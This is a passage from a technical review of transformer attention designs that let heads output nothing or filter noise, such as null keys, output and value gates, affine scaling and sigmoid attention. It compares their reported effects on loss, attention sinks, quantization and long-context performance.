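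A sink token is an extra learned token at the start of every text. Its key and value are both learned, so unless the value is zero, it adds to the output of every head that attends to the token.

In *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, Wang (2026) compared all three designs in 10-million-parameter language models, training each from three random starts. Adding 1 to the denominator lowered the validation loss by 0.0160 on average, and the learned null key lowered it by 0.0185. The learned version did better from every start. The sink token lowered the loss by only 0.0025, less than the variation between starts. It seems to matter, at least at this size, that the leftover weight contributes exactly nothing.

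### Clipped softmax

*Quantizable Transformers*, a 2023 paper on low-precision models, also proposed two methods to help heads do nothing, clipped softmax and a gate. Clipped softmax stretches the weights to a slightly wider range, from $\gamma$ just below 0 to $\zeta$ at or just above 1, then sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.

Suppose $\gamma$ is −0.03 and $\zeta$ is 1. A softmax weight of 0.79 barely changes, but a weight of 0.02 becomes −0.009, which clipping turns into exactly zero. If 50 keys score equally, each has a softmax weight of 0.02, so all the weights become zero and the head outputs zero.

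This rejection still depends on relative relevance. The head would reject 50 perfect matches just as it rejects 50 poor ones. In a text of 34 tokens or fewer, at least one key always gets a nonzero weight, however badly it matches.

The gate multiplies the head's update by a number between 0 and 1. In BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, both methods let heads make partial updates without extreme values elsewhere in the network.

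### A gate on the head's output

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested gates in much larger models. Their best design computes a gate from the current token's vector $x_i$ and multiplies the head's output by it:

$$o_i' = \sigma(x_i W_g) \odot o_i$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each entry of the output has its own multiplier. A version that takes less compute uses one multiplier per head. The softmax weights still sum to one, but when the gate is nearly closed, the head outputs almost nothing however those weights are distributed.

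The gate depends on the current token, not on the keys. A head that connects pronouns to nouns could therefore open its gate for pronouns and close it for commas. But if a pronoun has no matching noun, the gate may stay open and the head will pass on the best of several poor matches, unless earlier layers have recorded in $x_i$ that the noun is missing. A null key can respond to the missing match because its effect depends on the scores. Merity and colleagues chose a sentinel for a similar reason. The gate has an advantage in long texts, where many poor matches can together outweigh a null key but have no direct effect on a gate computed from $x_i$.

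Qiu and colleagues trained models on 400 billion tokens. Each model has 15 billion parameters and uses about 2.5 billion of them per token. The table gives average perplexity on several test sets, accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU, and the average share of attention on the first token.

| Design | Perplexity | MMLU | Weight on first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 6.026 | 58.79 | 46.7% |
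| Output gate, one multiplier per entry | 5.761 | 60.82 | 4.8% |
| Output gate, one multiplier per head | 5.792 | 60.05 | 7.3% |
| Output gate shared by all heads | 5.801 | 60.06 | 30.1% |
| Value gate | 5.820 | 59.17 | 29.7% |
| Output gate that ignores the input | 5.917 | 59.02 | 36.4% |
| Output gate that stays above one half | 5.900 | 60.05 | 45.1% |
| Rescaled head outputs, no gate | 5.847 | 60.15 | Not reported |

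The best gate reduced perplexity by 4.4 per cent and raised accuracy on GSM8K from 52.9 to 55.3 per cent. It added 201 million parameters, but using the same number for extra queries lowered perplexity only to 5.953. A gate with one multiplier per head achieved most of the gain with 1.6 million parameters. The best gate's multipliers averaged 0.116, so most were nearly closed most of the time.

However, much of the gain came from changes that don't let heads output nothing. The gate that stays above one half, which can never silence a head, produced nearly half of the improvement in perplexity. Rescaling each head's output to a standard size produced two thirds of the improvement, although it stops a head from making a small update. Qiu and colleagues attribute this part of the gain to nonlinearity. Without a gate, the value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$ act as one matrix of limited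 rank, which restricts what the head can compute. A nonlinear step between them removes this restriction. The further gain from a gate that can close is consistent with a benefit from silencing heads, but such a gate is also more flexible in other ways.

The gain was smaller in models of 1.7 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Qiu and colleagues narrowed the gated model's feedforward layers to keep the number of parameters equal. With the gate, perplexity fell from 6.180 to 6.130, and accuracy rose from 59.1 to 59.6 per cent on MMLU and from 69.1 to 70.2 per cent on GSM8K. The gate also made training more stable. In a deeper model trained on a trillion tokens, training without the gate diverged at the highest learning rate they tried, while the gated model reached its best perplexity at that rate.

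### Gates and longer texts

Qiu and colleagues took models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and trained them further on texts of 32,000 tokens. They then extended the context length to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, a method that changes how the model rotates queries and keys to represent position. The table gives scores on RULER, a set of artificial tasks such as finding facts in long texts.

| Model | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
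|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, before extension | 88.9 | 79.5 | – | – |
| Output gate, before extension | 90.6 | 79.8 | – | – |
| Softmax, after extension | 82.9 | 37.9 | 37.5 | 31.7 |
| Output gate, after extension | 88.1 | 72.9 | 66.6 | 58.8 |

The gate made almost no difference at 32,000 tokens before the extension, so the sink did little harm at lengths the model had trained on. After the extension, the ungated model's score at 32,000 tokens fell by half. The texts were the same length as before, so added irrelevant text cannot have caused the fall. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the ungated model relies on a sink to control its attention, and that the sink stops working properly when the position encoding changes. The results at 128,000 tokens may therefore reflect how well the models adapt to YaRN more than how well they ignore irrelevant text.

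### How an output gate weakens the sink

The gate does not alter the softmax, so its effect on the first token's weight has to come through training. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, analyse how this happens. If $\delta_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the gated output at position $i$, the training signal for the value of token $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = \sum_{i \ge j} a_{ij}\, g_i \odot \delta_i$$

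Without the gate, a sink's value receives large contributions from all the positions that attend to it. A nearly closed gate $g_i$ shrinks position $i$'s contribution even if the attention weight stays the same.

Kim and colleagues trained 410-million-parameter models with and without the gate. The gate reduced the first token's average attention weight from 8.4 to 1.3 per cent. It also reduced the training signal for that token's value from 25 to 6 times the average for other tokens, and the largest activation from 320 to 67.

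They also examined whether a separate multiplier for each entry matters, using a gated model with a billion parameters. When many tokens attend to the same sink, their outputs share a pattern. After adjusting for the overall size of each entry, the gate preserved 74 per cent of the variance in the patterns most aligned with the sink and 94.5 per cent in those least aligned. Averaging the multipliers into one number per token raised these figures to 95.7 and 99.0 per cent. A gate with many multipliers can therefore weaken a sink's contribution without shrinking the rest of the output as much.

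### A gate on each value

The gate in Bu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Value-State Gated Attention for Mitigating Extreme-Token Phenomena in Transformers*, acts before the values are mixed. Each head computes a multiplier from the value itself, using a learned vector $w$:

$$g_j = \sigma(v_j \cdot w), \qquad o_i' = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, g_j v_j$$

The gate $g_j$ can reduce one token's contribution almost to zero while leaving the others intact. But $g_j$ does not depend on the query, so if it suppresses a token for one query, it suppresses that token for every query.

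Bu and colleagues designed the gate to break a cycle that Tianyu Guo and colleagues described. A head with no match puts weight on one token, and training then shortens that token's value to keep the output small. The shorter value makes the token a better place for unwanted weight, so it attracts more. The gate lets a head close $g_j$ instead of shortening $v_j$. As $g_j$ approaches zero, so does the gradient that reaches $v_j$ through it, and training no longer pushes the value to shrink.

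In an artificial task that required copying a token only after certain triggers, the value gate prevented a sink on the first token. In language models, however, Qiu's value gate left 29.7 per cent of the attention weight on the first token. Wang trained models of 124 million parameters and found 7.1 per cent with Bu's type of gate and 6.0 per cent without it. The first token's value vector had a normal length in the gated model because the gate, rather than a short vector, suppressed its contribution.

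One would expect this from a gate that ignores the query. The head still needs a sink for unwanted attention weight, but it can use a token whose gate is closed, so the sink's value vector no longer has to be short.

The value gate made models easier to store at low precision. Bu and colleagues converted BERT and OPT-125m, a small language model that generates text, to 8-bit numbers after training. At full precision, BERT's perplexity was 4.52 or 4.53 with every design.

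| Design | OPT, full precision | OPT, 8-bit | BERT, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 15.95 | 43.78 | 617.32 |
| Extra learned tokens | 15.85 | 123.81 | 913.67 |
| Learned sink | 15.92 | 17.31 | 4.79 |
| Gate computed from each key's token | 15.65 | 16.77 | 4.67 |
| Gate computed from each value | 15.49 | 16.42 | 4.64 |

Adding ordinary tokens as sinks did not help, probably because the model still had to give them extreme internal values. The differences between the learned sink and the two gates are small compared with how much 8-bit storage degraded plain softmax.

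### Separating silence from filtering

A value gate can both shrink a head's output and alter its mix of values. Wang separates these effects with a short lemma. Let $Z_i$ be the total of the gated weights:

$$Z_i = \sum_{l \le i} g_l\, a_{il}, \qquad r_{ij} = \frac{g_j\, a_{ij}}{Z_i}, \qquad o_i' = Z_i \sum_{j \le i} r_{ij}\, v_j$$

The proof is to multiply and divide by $Z_i$. The new weights $r_{ij}$ sum to one, so a value gate is equivalent to redistributing the weight among the keys and then scaling the output by $Z_i$. For example, with softmax weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 and gates of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.9, the redistributed weights are about 0.17, 0.41 and 0.41, and the output is about 23 per cent of the weighted average of the values.

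Wang tested redistribution alone by moving the gate into the softmax, so that the weights still summed to one. In models with 10, 50 and 124 million parameters, the gates stayed almost fully open and the loss fell by at most 0.0017. The same gate lowered the loss by 0.0037 to 0.0069 when it acted on the values, where the total weight could fall below one. Removing a key's contribution therefore seems to help more than giving its weight to other keys.

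Wang uses "abstention" for the ability to output nothing and "noise filtering" for the ability to suppress unwanted content in a value. Values need filtering because a model stores more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the vectors for different features overlap. A value can therefore contain traces of features that are irrelevant to the head, and averaging values passes these traces on.

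To measure the two abilities separately, Wang trained models with a null key, a value gate or both. Models of the same size were trained on the same educational web text in the same order, and each result is an average over three random starts, except where noted. The table shows the reduction in validation loss compared with plain softmax, and the average share of attention on the null key in models without a value gate. The shares for the models with 50 and 124 million parameters come from one start.

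| Parameters | Null key | Value gate | Both | Gain from adding the gate to the null key | Weight on null key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.0185 | 0.0113 | 0.0221 | 0.0036 | 12% |
| 50 million | 0.0068 | 0.0094 | 0.0133 | 0.0065 | 27% |
| 124 million | 0.0052 | 0.0091 | 0.0106 | 0.0054 | 31% |
| 350 million | 0.0103 | – | 0.0193 | 0.0089 | 54% |

At 124 million parameters, the effects of the null key and the gate overlap only partly. Using both gives a gain of 0.0106, which is more than either gives alone but less than 0.0143, the sum of their separate gains. Wang attributes the gate's additional gain to filtering and concludes that filtering matters as much as abstention once models reach 350 million parameters.

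The averages at that size are uncertain. The null key reduced the loss by 0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026 from the three starts, so most of its average comes from the second run. Adding the gate reduced the loss by 0.0115, 0.0034 and 0.0118, which is several times the null key's reduction in the first and third runs.

It is also uncertain whether the additional gain comes from removing noise. Wang notes that measuring loss cannot distinguish this use of the scaling factor $Z_i$ from others. Qiu's results suggest another possibility, that any nonlinear step between $W_V$ and $W_O$ helps. The gates in Wang's models depended mostly on which token they were processing. They suppressed punctuation and words such as *the* and *and* most strongly, and token identity explained 77 per cent of the variation in the gates computed from the value's direction.

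### Why larger models use the null key more but gain less

In Wang's experiments, the null key's share of attention rose from 12 to 31 per cent between 10 and 124 million parameters, while its benefit fell from 0.0185 to 0.0052. The share measures how much weight the heads put on the null key when one is available, whereas the benefit also depends on how well the same model performs without one.

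Wang suggests that the first token becomes a better substitute for a null key in larger models. Without a null key, the first token received 6 per cent of the attention at 124 million parameters, and its value vector was 42 per cent as long as typical ones. At 350 million parameters, it received 11 per cent, and its value vector was 36 per cent as long. With a null key, the first token received less than 1 per cent at both sizes, and its value vector had a normal length.

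The first token cannot be the only substitute for the null key, since 11 per cent is far less than the 54 per cent that the null key received. Wang also found that in the plain softmax model with 350 million parameters, 46 per cent of the attention went to keys whose values were among the shortest quarter in their head, compared with 13 per cent in the model with a null key. At 50 million parameters, the figures were 35 and 22 per cent. Plain softmax models thus seem to spread much of their unwanted weight over many tokens with short values, and to do so more as they grow.

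The benefit declines less regularly with model size than the averages suggest. The decline is clear between 10 and 50 million parameters, where it appears in every start, but at 124 million the gains from the three starts were 0.0101, 0.0018 and 0.0036, a range that includes the gains at 50 million. The smallest models also trained for only 6,000 steps, on texts half as long, whereas the 50-million-parameter models trained for 29,000 steps. A null key might help mainly early in training, before a model has learned a substitute. Comparing the loss curves of one model size with and without a null key could test this.

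### Adding noise to the values

Wang also tested whether the designs protect a trained model from interference. For each head and text, Wang added a vector to each of the shortest quarter of the values. Each vector had the direction of a value from another position, usually in an unrelated text, and its length was a multiple of the head's median value length. The table shows how much this increased the loss of models with 124 million parameters, each trained once. The length gate, a second type of value gate, suppresses values shorter than a learned threshold.

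| Design | Weight on altered values | Loss increase, noise of 0.4 | Loss increase, noise of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 36% | 0.110 | 4.95 |
| Null key | 20% | 0.021 | 3.16 |
| Length gate | 44% | 0.042 | 6.82 |
| Bu's type of gate | 22% | 0.029 | 1.89 |
| Null key and Bu's type of gate | 19% | 0.020 | 1.77 |

The null key protects the model because heads with it put less weight on the altered values. Heads with the length gate put more weight on those values than plain softmax heads do, but weak noise does less damage because the gate suppresses the short values that contain it. Strong noise makes the values long enough to pass the gate, and the model then does worse than one with plain softmax. Bu's type of gate copes better with strong noise but is vulnerable to noise along the gate's learned direction. In a separate test that altered half of the values, noise of 0.4 along that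 direction raised the loss by 0.56, compared with 0.05 in a random direction.

The test puts plain softmax at a disadvantage because it adds noise to short values, which plain softmax uses in place of a null key to keep unwanted updates small. The test also alters values inside the model rather than adding text to the prompt, so it shows that null keys and gates protect against one kind of internal disturbance, but not that they help a model ignore distracting passages. BlockSearch's null key, for example, barely improved its search of large collections.

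### Affine-scaled attention

Bae and colleagues tested null keys and output gates in larger models, alongside a design of their own. Affine-scaled attention multiplies the softmax weights by a number $\alpha_i$ computed from the current token, then adds the same amount to every key:

$$a'_{ij} = \alpha_i\, a_{ij} + \frac{\bar\alpha - \alpha_i}{N}$$

Here $\bar\alpha$ is a running average of the multiplier during training. When $\alpha_i$ is below this average, the head moves towards an even average over all the keys. When $\alpha_i$ is above $\bar\alpha$, the added amount is negative, and weak matches can get negative weights.

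If $N$ is the number of keys the query can access, the $\alpha_i$ terms cancel and the weights sum to $\bar\alpha$ for every query. Bae and colleagues define $N$ as the key sequence length and measured totals that varied widely, which would make sense if $N$ also counts the tokens hidden by the causal mask. In either case, lowering $\alpha_i$ does not generally bring the head's output close to zero. The output is small only if the values nearly cancel when the head averages them evenly.

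Bae and colleagues trained models of 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, using larger models as teachers. They tested the output gate only at the two larger sizes. The table gives perplexity on C4, a collection of web text, and average accuracy on six tests of common-sense reasoning.

| Design | 0.5B perplexity | 1B perplexity | 3B perplexity | 0.5B accuracy | 1B accuracy | 3B accuracy |
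|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 71.7 | 61.9 | 44.9 | 50.6 | 56.7 | 60.8 |
| Null key | 81.5 | 68.3 | 48.5 | 50.8 | 56.7 | 61.6 |
| Affine scaling | 70.6 | 58.9 | 40.8 | 51.3 | 57.2 | 62.4 |
| Output gate | – | 56.6 | 44.6 | – | 57.1 | 61.6 |
| Affine scaling and output gate | – | 56.2 | 42.7 | – | 58.0 | 63.1 |

In Bae and colleagues' experiments, the null key raised perplexity by 8 to 14 per cent, although it hardly changed the training loss and hardly reduced accuracy. This conflicts with Wang's results, in which the null key lowered the loss at every size and also lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text, from 58.1 to 57.0 at 124 million parameters. Bae and colleagues' models learned from a teacher, which may have affected the result, but they did not train the same models without one. They report no repeated runs, so we don't know how much of the difference is chance.

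Affine scaling outperformed plain softmax on both measures at every size, which suggests that changing the weights can help even if the head cannot output zero. The output gate is harder to compare fairly in this experiment because it added 264 million parameters to the 3-billion-parameter model, while affine scaling added only 2 million.

### Released models and the million-token question

Null keys and output gates are no longer only experimental. Wang examined the released weights of gpt-oss-20b, which include a learned null-key score for every head. According to Kim and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) uses the output gate. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) report in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* that Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, uses the gate in only 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 replace softmax attention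 with a fixed-size summary that the model updates as it processes the text.

Wang ran gpt-oss-20b on eight Wikipedia excerpts of 1,024 tokens. Half of its layers attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens. In those layers, the null key received 48 per cent of the attention, and the first token received 0.3 per cent of the rest. In the layers that attend to the whole text, the null key received 34 per cent. Six of these twelve layers still put 9 to 17 per cent of the remaining weight on the first token. Its value vector was at least as long as typical ones, so the first token contributed to the output in these layers instead of acting as a sink that adds almost nothing.

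The average learned score in each layer ranged from 1.1 to 4.1 and was higher in layers that could attend to the whole text. This difference makes sense because a head that compares more keys needs a higher threshold to output nothing. But each score is fixed after training, so the threshold cannot rise as the text gets longer.

Qiu and colleagues measured attention to the first token in models trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, and ran long-context tests on up to 128,000 tokens. Rizwan and colleagues ask whether the output gate still prevents sinks at a million tokens, but they have not yet measured this. They describe a plan to test Kimi K3 and report a pilot with models of about a million parameters, trained on sequences of 96 tokens and tested on sequences of up to 768.

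The pilot was inconclusive about the gate. The first token received 32 per cent of the attention without a gate and 26 per cent with one, but the ungated models ranged from 9 to 46 per cent across three starts. The gates had not learned to close after 1,500 training steps. Their average value was 0.69, compared with 0.116 in Qiu's model.

Changing the training task had a clearer effect. When Rizwan and colleagues trained the ungated model to predict only the final answer instead of every token, the first token's share of attention fell from 32 to 5 per cent. All three starts gave almost the same figure. This fits the view that sinks form because heads must produce an output at many positions where they have nothing useful to read. But the models answered only about a third of the questions correctly, and picking one of the four candidate values in the text at random would have scored 25 per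 cent.

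## Sigmoid attention: weighing each key on its own

A null key or an output gate can shrink a softmax head's output, but the keys still compete for weight. Sigmoid attention ends the competition. It drops the division by the sum and applies the sigmoid function to each score separately:

$$a_{ij} = \sigma(s_{ij} + b) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}} + e^{-b}}$$

The head adds the bias $b$ to every score, so a key whose score is $-b$ gets a weight of one half. Each weight depends on only one query and one key, so the weights can add up to anything from almost zero to almost the number of keys. Gollapudi and colleagues prove that adding a single null key to softmax attention multiplies the whole output by one sigmoid gate. In sigmoid attention, each key instead gets the weight that softmax would give it if the only other key were a null key with a score of $-b$.

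With $b = -\ln 3$, or about −1.10, the scores 2, 0 and 0 give weights of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.25, which total 1.21. The scores −8, −10 and −10 give weights that total 0.0001. The head's output now reflects how good the match is, and the head needs no sink to output almost nothing.

### Setting the bias

Without a bias, a score of zero gives a weight of one half. Scores are close to zero at the start of training, so a head with 4,096 keys would begin with a total weight of about 2,048, compared with one for softmax. *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends $b = -\ln n$, where $n$ is the length of the context. Each of $n$ keys with a score of zero then gets a weight of $1/(n+1)$, and the total is close to one.

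They also show that if all the scores lie between $m$ and $M$, exactly one value of $b$ makes the weights sum to one, and it lies between $-\ln(n-1) - M$ and $-\ln(n-1) - m$. The ideal bias depends on the scores, which nobody knows in advance, but in long texts the $\ln(n-1)$ term matters most.

For $n = 4{,}096$, the bias is about −8.3. If every key scores 0, each gets a weight of about 0.00024, and the weights total about 1. If every key scores −4, the total is about 0.02, so the head outputs almost nothing. When scores are well below 8.3, each weight is roughly $e^{s}/n$, so the head behaves like softmax with the sum of exponentials replaced by $n$. Weak matches therefore keep the same proportions as in softmax, but the weights of strong matches level off at one.

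The table shows what happens when the text becomes eight times as long, with and without a change in the bias.

| Keys | Bias | Weight of a key that scores 10 | Total if all keys score 0 | Total if all keys score −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | −8.3 | 0.84 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| 32,768 | −8.3 | 0.84 | 8.0 | 0.15 |
| 32,768 | −10.4 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.02 |

If the bias stays the same, the totals grow eightfold, and irrelevant keys that score 0 together get more than nine times the relevant key's weight. Lowering the bias restores the totals but cuts the relevant key's weight from 0.84 to 0.40, although its score has not changed. Softmax would reduce the weight by the same amount if the other keys scored 0. Lowering the bias as the context grows therefore brings back dilution, even though each key's weight no longer depends on the other keys' scores.

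The number of keys a token can attend to also grows within a single text. Ramapuram and colleagues set $n$ to the maximum length in their language models and used the same bias at every position. With a bias of −8.3, the hundredth token gives its 100 keys a total weight of only 0.02 if they all score 0. Heads therefore need higher scores near the start of a text to reach the same total weight as near the end.

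### What competition did for softmax

Competition between keys lowers the weights of irrelevant ones in a softmax model, but a sigmoid model has to learn to lower them through their scores. Suppose one key scores 10 and 4,095 others score 0. Both methods give the first key a weight of 0.84. Softmax leaves a total of 0.16 for the others, but sigmoid gives them a total of 1.0, because one key's high score doesn't reduce the other keys' weights. To bring that total down to 0.16, the sigmoid model would also have to learn to score the irrelevant keys at about −1.85, while a softmax model only has to learn the gap between the scores.

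Competition is especially useful when exactly one token matters. In *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025) analyse a task in which each text is a sequence of random vectors and the right answer depends on just one of them. The relevant vector tends to point further in a certain hidden direction than the others. Duranthon and colleagues prove that a softmax head can reach the lowest error possible for any method. Given the text, the probability that a vector is the relevant one is proportional to the exponential of its match with the hidden direction, and a softmax head that has learned that direction has weights exactly equal to these probabilities.

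They also tested an S-shaped function much like the sigmoid, which weighs each vector separately and has a learned bias. It did not reach the lowest possible error, and it did worse when the length of the texts varied. A simplified case shows why. If nothing marks the relevant vector, the best a head can do is give each of $L$ vectors a weight of $1/L$. When $L$ is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, softmax does this automatically and has an average squared error of 0.39, compared with 1 for always answering zero. A head whose weights ignore the length has to use the same weight every time, and the best choice, one half, gives an error of 0.50. With a bias of $-\ln L$ and suitably scaled values, the error would be 0.41, so most of the extra error in this case comes from ignoring the length.

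The task favours softmax by design, because every text contains exactly one relevant vector. Softmax would lose this advantage in texts where nothing is relevant.

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Sigmoid Self-Attention is Better than Softmax Self-Attention*. They treat attention as a mixture of experts, a weighted sum of simpler functions, and calculate how many training examples it takes to learn those functions to within an error of $\epsilon$. They consider two kinds of function, neural networks and polynomials, and two conditions on the weights. In three of the four cases, sigmoid and softmax need the same order of examples. In the fourth, with polynomials and weights that vary with the input, sigmoid needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ examples, so halving the error takes about four times as much data. For softmax, the number grows exponentially in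 a power of $1/\epsilon$.

The fourth case is the closest to real attention, where values are linear functions of the input. But the sigmoid rates were derived assuming that a sigmoid mixture generated the data, so they do not show that sigmoid attention suits language better than softmax. Yan and colleagues found that sigmoid and softmax attention performed about equally well in their language-modelling experiments.

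The softmax denominator also controls the size of the output, which may matter more than making the weights sum to exactly one. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025) reports on models with about 300 million parameters that keep the exponentials but replace the sum in the denominator. The loss followed that of softmax almost exactly when the replacement rescaled the output to a standard size, and was slightly higher when the replacement was a learned gate. These results show only that the weights need not sum to one. Neither replacement changes the proportions between the weights, so these models still favour the best match as strongly as softmax does.

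### Keeping early outputs small

Ramapuram and colleagues found that sigmoid models at first trained worse than softmax models, and traced the problem to very large attention outputs early in training. In a one-layer language model with texts of up to 4,096 tokens, a bias based on $-\ln n$ solved the problem. So did ALiBi, a position encoding that subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to the distance between the query and the key. The penalty pushes most weights towards zero from the start. It also limits the total weight in longer texts, because distant keys add very little. However, a head with a steep penalty gives a distant token almost no weight even if it is relevant.

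The bias can differ from $-\ln n$. On texts of up to 512 tokens, where $-\ln n$ is −6.2, training became more stable and the loss fell as Ramapuram and colleagues lowered the bias from −1 to −10, but −15 was too low. At −10, 512 keys that score 0 have a total weight of only 0.02, so heads seem able to learn well even when their outputs start near zero.

Even with these measures, a model with a billion parameters showed slight instabilities on texts of 4,096 tokens. Ramapuram and colleagues fixed them by rescaling the attention layer's output to a standard size before adding it to the residual stream. This removes part of the benefit of sigmoid attention, because the layer as a whole can no longer make a small update when all its matches are poor. One head can still output almost nothing while others in its layer are active.

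"Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention" proves that a transformer with sigmoid attention can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences, provided that reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way and that the inputs stay within a bounded region. Earlier work had proved the same for softmax with two heads per layer, while the sigmoid proof needs four. Like most results of this kind, the sigmoid result guarantees that a suitable model exists but not that training will find it.

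A second theorem limits how much a small change in the input vectors can change the output. If no vector is longer than $R$ and the scores stay within fixed limits, this sensitivity grows at most in proportion to $R^2$. For softmax, earlier work found inputs whose sensitivity grows exponentially in $R^2$. The comparison somewhat favors sigmoid, because longer vectors usually also produce higher scores, which raise the constant in the bound, up to a multiple of $n$. When Ramapuram and colleagues measured the sensitivity directly, it was far below the theoretical limits for both methods, and lower for sigmoid than for softmax.

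### Speed and accuracy

Softmax has to sum over all the keys before it can finish any weight, and fast software also has to track the highest score. Sigmoid attention needs neither step, and it moves less data while doing about the same amount of arithmetic. Ramapuram and colleagues wrote a version for graphics processors that ran 17 per cent faster than FlashAttention-2, a widely used softmax program, when computing outputs, and 6.5 per cent faster in training. In complete image models, where attention is only part of the work, the gains were about 8 per cent for computing outputs and 4 per cent for training.

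Sigmoid matched softmax on image classification and on three methods of learning from unlabelled images. It relied on LayerScale, a learned multiplier that starts at 0.0001 and keeps each layer's early updates small. Without LayerScale, accuracy on the ImageNet test fell by 1 per cent. In speech recognition, models with 255 million parameters made almost the same number of errors with either method. With RoPE, the usual rotation of queries and keys, softmax got 2.2 per cent of words wrong on clear recordings and 5.5 per cent on harder ones, compared with 2.3 and 5.4 per cent for sigmoid.

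The results for language are more mixed. The table gives average scores on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning. Where Ramapuram and colleagues tried sigmoid both with and without a bias, the table shows the better result.

| Parameters | Text length | Position encoding | Rescaled attention output | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2,048 | ALiBi | No | 49.4 | 49.5 |
| 1 billion | 2,048 | RoPE | No | 50.6 | 48.3 |
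| 1 billion | 2,048 | ALiBi | Yes | 50.9 | 49.4 |
| 1 billion | 4,096 | ALiBi | No | 49.2 | 48.2 |
| 1 billion | 4,096 | ALiBi | Yes | 49.4 | 50.2 |
| 1 billion | 4,096 | RoPE | Yes | 50.3 | 49.6 |
| 7 billion | 4,096 | ALiBi | Yes | 59.0 | 59.6 |

Sigmoid does better than softmax in three of the seven comparisons, all with ALiBi, and worse in both comparisons with RoPE. Gu and colleagues' billion-parameter models also had a slightly higher loss with sigmoid than with softmax. At 7 billion parameters, the sigmoid model scored slightly higher and trained 1.13 times as fast, but only with ALiBi and the rescaled output. Because that combination penalises distant tokens and fixes the size of each layer's update, the result is weak evidence that letting the total attention weight vary helps.

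Most of these tests use short questions, so they cannot show whether sigmoid models are better at ignoring long stretches of irrelevant text. The section on screening covers Nakanishi's comparison of 12 attention mechanisms, which includes sigmoid.

### Fewer sinks

A sigmoid head can bring its output close to zero by giving every key a low score, so it should need a sink less. Li and colleagues trained 152-million-parameter language models and found that the softmax model developed a sink on the first token from the fifth layer onwards, while the sigmoid model largely avoided one. They attribute this to the lack of a fixed total for the attention weights, which keeps the first token's output from varying so much more than the outputs at later positions.

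Ramapuram and colleagues also released two 7-billion-parameter models, one with softmax attention and one with sigmoid. Varre and colleagues ran both on text from the Pile, a large mixed collection, and found that attention was much more concentrated in the softmax model. They measured concentration as the average share of a head's total weight that went to its highest-scoring token.

This measure counts concentration on any token, including a relevant word. It also leaves out the total weight, so a sigmoid head that gives one key 0.018 and all the others 0.002 together counts as 90 per cent concentrated, although it outputs almost nothing. The comparison therefore supports the view that softmax encourages heads to concentrate on one token, but it does not show how often the sigmoid model's heads output almost nothing.

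Varre and colleagues counted the heads in their small two-layer models that, at positions with random tokens, gave the first token more than 90 per cent of their weight. As in Gu and colleagues' experiments, sigmoid weights produced more such heads when the model divided them by their sum than when it did not. The division, rather than the exponential function, therefore seems to encourage sinks.

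Singling out one token can also make a model fragile. Varre and colleagues trained small classifiers on texts in which every token revealed the right label by itself. Changing one token often reversed the prediction of a single-head softmax model, because the head relied on one token and ignored the rest. The weakness gradually disappeared in models with more heads and layers, where different heads relied on different tokens.

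### Genes instead of words

Independent weights might help more in data where many tokens are relevant at once. Sadashivaiah, Dasoulas and colleagues (2026), in *Better Models, Faster Training*, tried sigmoid attention on single-cell data, where each sequence lists the genes active in one cell. They argue that attending to one gene should not have to reduce attention to another, because several regulatory proteins can activate the same gene simultaneously.

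They trained four models with 160 million parameters on data from 131.6 million cells, one with softmax and one with sigmoid at each of two context lengths, about 2,000 and 4,000 genes. The models had to predict hidden parts of each cell's data. On all six held-out datasets, sigmoid had a lower loss at both lengths. With the longer context, the sigmoid model's vectors for cells of the same type were also closer together on all six. Sigmoid had a better combined score, which included two measures of clustering, on four of the six. On a dataset of heart cells, the average distance between cell types was 25 per cent greater with sigmoid, and it separated all 28 pairs of types better than softmax.

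This is the clearest advantage for sigmoid in any of these studies, and it fits the argument about genes. It may not carry over to language, where a head often has to find one particular word. The single-cell models also have no causal mask, so every gene's query can attend to the whole cell, and the number of keys is the same at every position.

Sadashivaiah and colleagues also tested training stability on sequences of 8,192 tokens. They switched off gradient clipping, a standard precaution that limits the size of each training step. After about 55,000 steps, the softmax model broke down, with its gradient growing from about 100 to 1.6 million and scores in the first layer growing from about 20 to 230 million. The sigmoid model completed all 80,000 steps normally. With clipping, and on shorter sequences, both kinds of model had trained smoothly.

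They attribute the difference partly to the sigmoid's derivative, which never exceeds one quarter. That cannot be the whole reason, because softmax has the same limit. Ramapuram and colleagues show that a weight $a$ changes with its own score at the rate $a(1-a)$ under either function. The other reason they give is more plausible. In softmax, every score affects every weight, so a disturbance in one score changes the weights of all the keys.

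### Sigmoid weights and absolute relevance

Sigmoid attention comes clearly closer than softmax to Nakanishi's definition of absolute relevance. Its weights need not add up to a fixed total, no weight can exceed one, and a key's weight does not depend on what the other keys contain. Adding the same constant to every score changes the sigmoid weights but not the softmax weights, so training with a sigmoid has to score good matches above poor ones and also set the scores at the right level relative to $-b$.

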